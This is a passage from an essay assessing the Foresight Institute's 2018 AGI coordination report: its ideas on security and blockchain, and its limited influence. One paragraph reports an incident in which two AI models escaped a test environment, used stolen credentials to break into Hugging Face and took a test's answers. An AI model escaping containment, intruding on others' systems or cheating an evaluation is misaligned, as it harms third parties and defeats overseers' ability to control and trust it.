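Duettmann and colleagues thought that safety research lagged partly because progress was hard to measure. Junior researchers need clear results to get jobs and grants, and improvements in a system's capabilities are easier to show than improvements in its alignment with human values. The report advises senior researchers to break safety agendas into manageable problems and to publish partial solutions. It also suggests presenting safety as a form of security, so that people see an unsafe system as one that doesn't work.

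Part of the field now looks much like this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. These are concrete jobs with results that others can discuss. But testing for bad behavior is easier to define than preventing it, so the original difficulty remains.

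### Can anyone secure the computers?

According to the chapter on computer security, many computer systems are "insecurable," meaning they cannot be made secure. A secure program can still run on a flawed operating system, and a secure operating system can still run on hardware that someone tampered with during manufacturing. Much of the hardware used in the United States depends on Chinese suppliers, and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks showed how deeply American agencies had penetrated modern devices. Replacing everything would mean rebuilding an ecosystem worth trillions of dollars.

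The report's main technical recommendation is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved mathematically that it meets its security specification. It had also withstood a full simulated attack, which Duettmann and colleagues say no other software had done. They acknowledge that the proof assumes an accurate model of the hardware, which is a large reservation because they call hardware one of the hardest parts to secure in the same chapter. A microkernel also needs drivers, file systems and applications on top of it, and the proof doesn't make those safe.

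The report advises governments to disclose software flaws to the people who can fix them. The US National Security Agency both protects American systems and attacks foreign ones, so it has an incentive to keep zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) for its own use. The report suggests that the agency collect and disclose flaws, perhaps with a 12-year deadline for those the government already holds.

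The chapter's boldest forecast is quoted from a 2017 paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann. They predicted software that could find new zero-days while attacking a target, instead of relying on a stockpile as attackers did at the time. They said existing computer architectures would not survive such software, and they expected it to arrive before AGI.

The first part has come true. Nolan describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into the AI company Hugging Face and take the answers to a test. Three months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, reports a real jump in the model's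 ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but describes a practical gain in finding them as less certain. All this happened before any system clearly met the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The prediction that existing systems would not survive looks too pessimistic so far. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, a modest success for "defense in depth," which means expecting attackers to get through some barriers and protecting what lies behind them. The report doubted that this approach would work against AI.

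In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The maintainers released emergency fixes, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The 2018 chapter treats flaw-finding software as a weapon and doesn't discuss how much it could help defenders.

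The PHP case also shows limits in the report's remedies. A secure kernel might keep a hijacked web server from damaging other programs on the same machine, but it wouldn't protect the data the server handles. If researchers with commercial models can find critical flaws in such widely used software, a government that keeps a flaw secret for 12 years runs a large risk that someone else will find it. Governments now have a stronger reason to disclose flaws than they did in 2018, and they need to do it much faster.

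### Blockchain

Duettmann and colleagues saw blockchains as a possible route to more secure computing. Anyone who finds a flaw in a cryptocurrency system can steal from it, so each system in effect offers hackers a huge reward. Victims usually have no recourse unless most users agree to reverse the record. According to the report, weak systems therefore fail early and publicly, leaving only ones that seem "bulletproof." The world could gradually move its important software onto those systems before attacks become bad enough to destroy ordinary ones.

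Large thefts in 2025 undermine this argument. In February, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. They tampered with the wallet software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so that a malicious transaction looked routine, but they didn't break the Ethereum blockchain itself. Bybit borrowed to cover the loss and stayed in business. The blockchain may have been as robust as the report hoped, but people use it through ordinary computers that are easier to attack.

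The theft from Balancer, a trading system that runs on blockchains, is a bigger problem for the report, which expected constant attack to weed out weak systems of this kind. Balancer had operated for years and several firms had audited its code, but in November 2025 attackers exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million. The error was in Balancer's own smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out agreed terms automatically, while the blockchains themselves worked as designed. A long record of survival shows only that past attackers failed, so it becomes less reassuring as AI gets better at finding flaws.

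The report also suggests using blockchains to support agreements. Smart contracts could record what each party does in a log that reveals any tampering. Duettmann and colleagues admit that such contracts can't cover every situation and are hard to connect to consequences in the real world. In an AGI agreement, the log would also preserve any false report from a laboratory, so inspectors would still have to find out what the laboratory was doing.

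The report also proposes a market for safety research. Researchers could buy shares that pay out if a line of work succeeds, then profit by contributing small advances, instead of competing for one large prize. The report warns that people could use similar markets to reward crimes, but it doesn't address the more basic problem of deciding whether the research succeeded. If progress on safety is as hard to measure as the report's chapter on safety research says, traders would struggle to agree on when the shares should pay out.

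## What influence did the report have?

There is no public evidence that the 2018 report changed a decision by any government or company. Its clearest use was at the Foresight Institute's own meeting a year later. The institute's later projects took up some of the same themes, and several participants went on to influential jobs, but it is hard to credit the report with either.

### The 2019 meeting

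Foresight held the next meeting in San Francisco on June 20, 2019. Of the 53 people on its participant list, 17 had also been on the 2018 list. Only Duettmann and Peter Eckersley co-wrote both reports.

Brian Tse of the Future of Humanity Institute led a session on China. Duettmann and colleagues' 2019 report includes Tse's summary, which opens with the 2018 advice to "encourage early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes." The 2018 example was governments cooperating on driverless cars, but Tse wanted AI developers to take the lead, through partnerships between labs, industry and academic consortia, and communities of experts. Such contacts might survive a quarrel between governments. Tse's issues were accidents, misuse, racing, and a commitment to share the benefits of AI widely. These are not low-stakes issues, since a company that agrees not to race may give up its lead.

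Tse thought the timing was good. Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, and President Xi Jinping had told a 2018 conference in Shanghai that China was willing to work with other countries on AI. But few organizations in China worked on the risks of AGI, compared with more than ten elsewhere, and no mechanism existed to coordinate Chinese and foreign efforts. Tse proposed an initiative to fill that gap. Washington's tightening checks on Chinese investment and academic exchanges were one obstacle. Another was the fear that even well-meant technical exchanges could harm a country's security.

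Tse later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and on contacts between Chinese and foreign experts. This is the closest thing to a practical result connected with the report. However, Tse was already preparing a study of the subject at Oxford, so the 2018 advice probably supported a plan Tse would have had anyway.

Another session returned to blockchains, which the 2018 report had also discussed. Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative suggested that AI chips could generate "Proof-of-Training" tokens as developers trained their models. Other countries could treat a sudden jump in the number of tokens as a warning that someone might be near a breakthrough, and would have a chance to ease tensions. A laboratory with something to hide would try to train its model without generating tokens, a weakness the scheme shares with the tamper-proof logs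 proposed in 2018.

The economist Robin Hanson led a session on what happens if AI becomes powerful in many places at once instead of in one dominant system, a question the 2018 report had mostly avoided. The group's most urgent worry was whether technology is making it easier for a few people to kill everyone, followed by whether humans would lose influence and whether the world would settle into constant conflict, as in medieval times.

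Hanson's group also compared two ways to protect people from losing their income to automation, though the session produced more questions than answers. Under a "windfall clause," AI companies would promise in advance to share any profits above a very high level. The alternative was insurance against job losses, with insurers perhaps holding shares in AI companies. This insurance would need global reinsurance in case a local insurer couldn't pay.

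### Citations and a copy on another website

Searches found no paper or policy document from outside Foresight that cites the 2018 report, though they could easily have missed a footnote. Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) might be expected to cite it, since it appeared in a journal issue that two of the report's authors edited. Carlson proposes using blockchains to control access to AGI technology and to keep an audit trail of its use, which is close to the report's own chapter on the subject. The preprint's 64 references include several works by Yampolskiy but not the Foresight report.

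Citations of the report could be confused with those of a similarly titled 2019 paper, Imbrie and Kania's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cite Imbrie and Kania's paper.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a copy of the Foresight report on its website. The site's online library separates the think tank's own publications from "external publications," so the copy is probably there as background reading. The report's Creative Commons license lets anyone repost it. Somebody at the think tank presumably thought the report worth keeping, but hosting a copy doesn't mean the think tank endorses its advice.

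### The special issue and the book

Duettmann and Yampolskiy edited a special issue of the journal Big Data and Cognitive Computing, which accepted papers until May 31, 2019. Its call for papers, *Artificial Superintelligence*, makes almost the same case for coordination as the report's executive summary, by Duettmann and colleagues. Both argue that coordination would allow more time to solve the ethical, technical and security problems, that researchers can start now because they know many of the relevant actors and can learn from history, and that rivalry between major powers makes the work urgent. Both also express hope for side benefits in dealing with other dangers, such as biotechnology, and for a society that is more robust, resilient and "antifragile," meaning that it would gain from shocks.

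In the report, the unilateralist's curse is the risk that one overoptimistic party goes ahead alone, but in the call for papers it is the problem of research projects that duplicate or undermine each other, which is a much milder worry.

It isn't clear which text came first. The call has no date, while Foresight's file of the report dates from November 2018. Two papers from the special issue are numbers 2 and 5 in the journal's 2019 volume, so they were probably being written in 2018. *Solving the AI Race*, a manuscript in the journal's format, went online on October 2, 2018, so the call may already have been out by then, but the format doesn't show that the manuscript was a response to this call. The order matters little because Duettmann wrote the executive summary and was one of the two editors who signed the call. The overlap is good evidence that an author reused an argument, but it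 isn't evidence that the report persuaded anyone else.

The special issue became a book of ten papers, Yampolskiy and Duettmann's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020). None of the papers' titles mentions China, the United States or great powers. Some papers are still fairly close to the report's subject, including one by Perry and Uuk on how governments make AI policy. Others are far from it, such as one by How on comparing AI tutoring systems in five schools and one by Ziesche and Yampolskiy on the welfare of AI systems.

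David Manheim and Nell Watson were the speakers when the Foresight Institute presented the book. Manheim's chapter describes how AI systems can fail through their effects on one another, with examples from poker-playing programs. Watson's is about machines that might turn on people to punish them for their moral failings. Both chapters are about how machines behave, which is a different problem from reaching an agreement between the United States and China.

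The special issue has 75,503 views by the journal's count. Those views are spread across papers on many subjects, and they don't measure how readers used the papers.

### Foresight's move toward decentralized AI

At the 2019 meeting, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Duettmann presented a draft book on "intelligent voluntary cooperation". They argue that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, because it solves problems that no individual could. They say that as long as people deal with each other voluntarily, civilization tends to change, imperfectly, in ways that benefit some people without harming others. AI systems with many different goals could join this system and trade with people, while strong computer security stopped anyone from using force. Nobody would then have to align a single all-powerful AI with human values.

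The draft also reuses the 2018 report's warning that rivals might attack a state close to AGI. The report gave this as a reason for states to coordinate, whereas the draft gives it as a reason to avoid concentrating AI in one place at all.

The plan depends on AI systems having something to gain from people. If AI systems could eventually do everything better and more cheaply by themselves, computer security might protect people's property but wouldn't give people much to sell. Hanson's session at the same meeting covered a related worry, that humans might lose influence in a decentralized world.

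The draft grew into *Gaming the Future*, an online book with its own book club. The Foresight Institute says workshops on cryptography, security and AI followed in 2022 and 2023. Through a single grant program, the institute funds work on multipolar AI scenarios, AI security risks and cryptographic tools for safe AI.

The meetings on AGI strategy seem to have lapsed. The Foresight Institute had planned the next one for March 20, 2020, but three days before that, San Francisco ordered its residents to stay at home because of Covid-19. When the institute later described its AI workshops, it mentioned none between the 2019 and 2022 meetings.

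The 2018 report probably didn't cause this change of direction. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had presented a paper on "decentralized approaches" to the risks of AGI at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 2017, more than a year before the meeting. The report's chapters on security and blockchain rely heavily on that paper. Foresight's later work therefore seems to continue an interest that predates the report.

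### What became of the participants?

Some people at the 2018 meeting later became influential in AI. Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Irving became its chief scientist. Malo Bourgon became chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jeffrey Ding became a professor at George Washington University and wrote a book on technology and the rise of great powers. Jim O'Neill became US deputy secretary of health and human services in 2025.

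Foresight invited people who were already active in the field or had useful expertise. Such people were likely to get important jobs whether or not they attended the one-day meeting in San Francisco, so it would be a mistake to credit the meeting with their later careers. Irving, Bourgon and Leung already worked for organizations in the field, and the executive summary names participants who were involved in recent AI policy projects. O'Neill's case is the clearest, since his later post was at a department where he had worked years before the meeting.

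Even participants who kept working on coordination built on other research. Seth Baum co-wrote *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), a review of how groups can act together on AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes the review as an extension of the institute's own earlier research, especially two papers on promoting beneficial AI and on lessons from other global risks.

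A participant's account of a decision that the meeting changed, or of a project that began there, would be better evidence, but no such account seems to be public. The meeting may still have had unrecorded effects, because one of its aims was to build trust between organizations, and people rarely mention useful introductions in what they publish.

### How does it compare with Dafoe's research agenda?

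Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda for the field. Version 1.0 is dated August 27, less than three months after the Foresight meeting, though the first draft goes back to July 2017. It covers much of the same ground as the Foresight report, including races between states, ways to end them, and how outsiders might verify an agreement. The communities also overlapped, as Dafoe thanks eight people from Foresight's 2018 participant list, including Leung, Irving, Carl Shulman and Jaan Tallinn.

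Dafoe's agenda became a common reference in later work on AI governance, while the Foresight report did not, partly because the two had different purposes. Dafoe wrote for researchers new to the field and gave them a large set of questions with reading for each. Duettmann and colleagues offered fewer research questions, and the annual meeting, which had a changing guest list, did not make anyone responsible for answering them.

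Dafoe also had students and a research center. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, credits his seminar on the global politics of AI with introducing its author to the subject. It also thanks Leung and Matthijs Maas, who both attended the Foresight meeting. Seminars and advisers probably did more to help people become researchers than either document could have alone.

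Another disadvantage was that much of the Foresight report summarizes work that its authors or others had published elsewhere, so a researcher who finds an idea useful has good reason to cite the original. Dafoe, for example, cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's paper directly for the danger that racing developers will neglect safety. Some readers could have found that paper, or Ding's study of China, through the Foresight report without citing the report.
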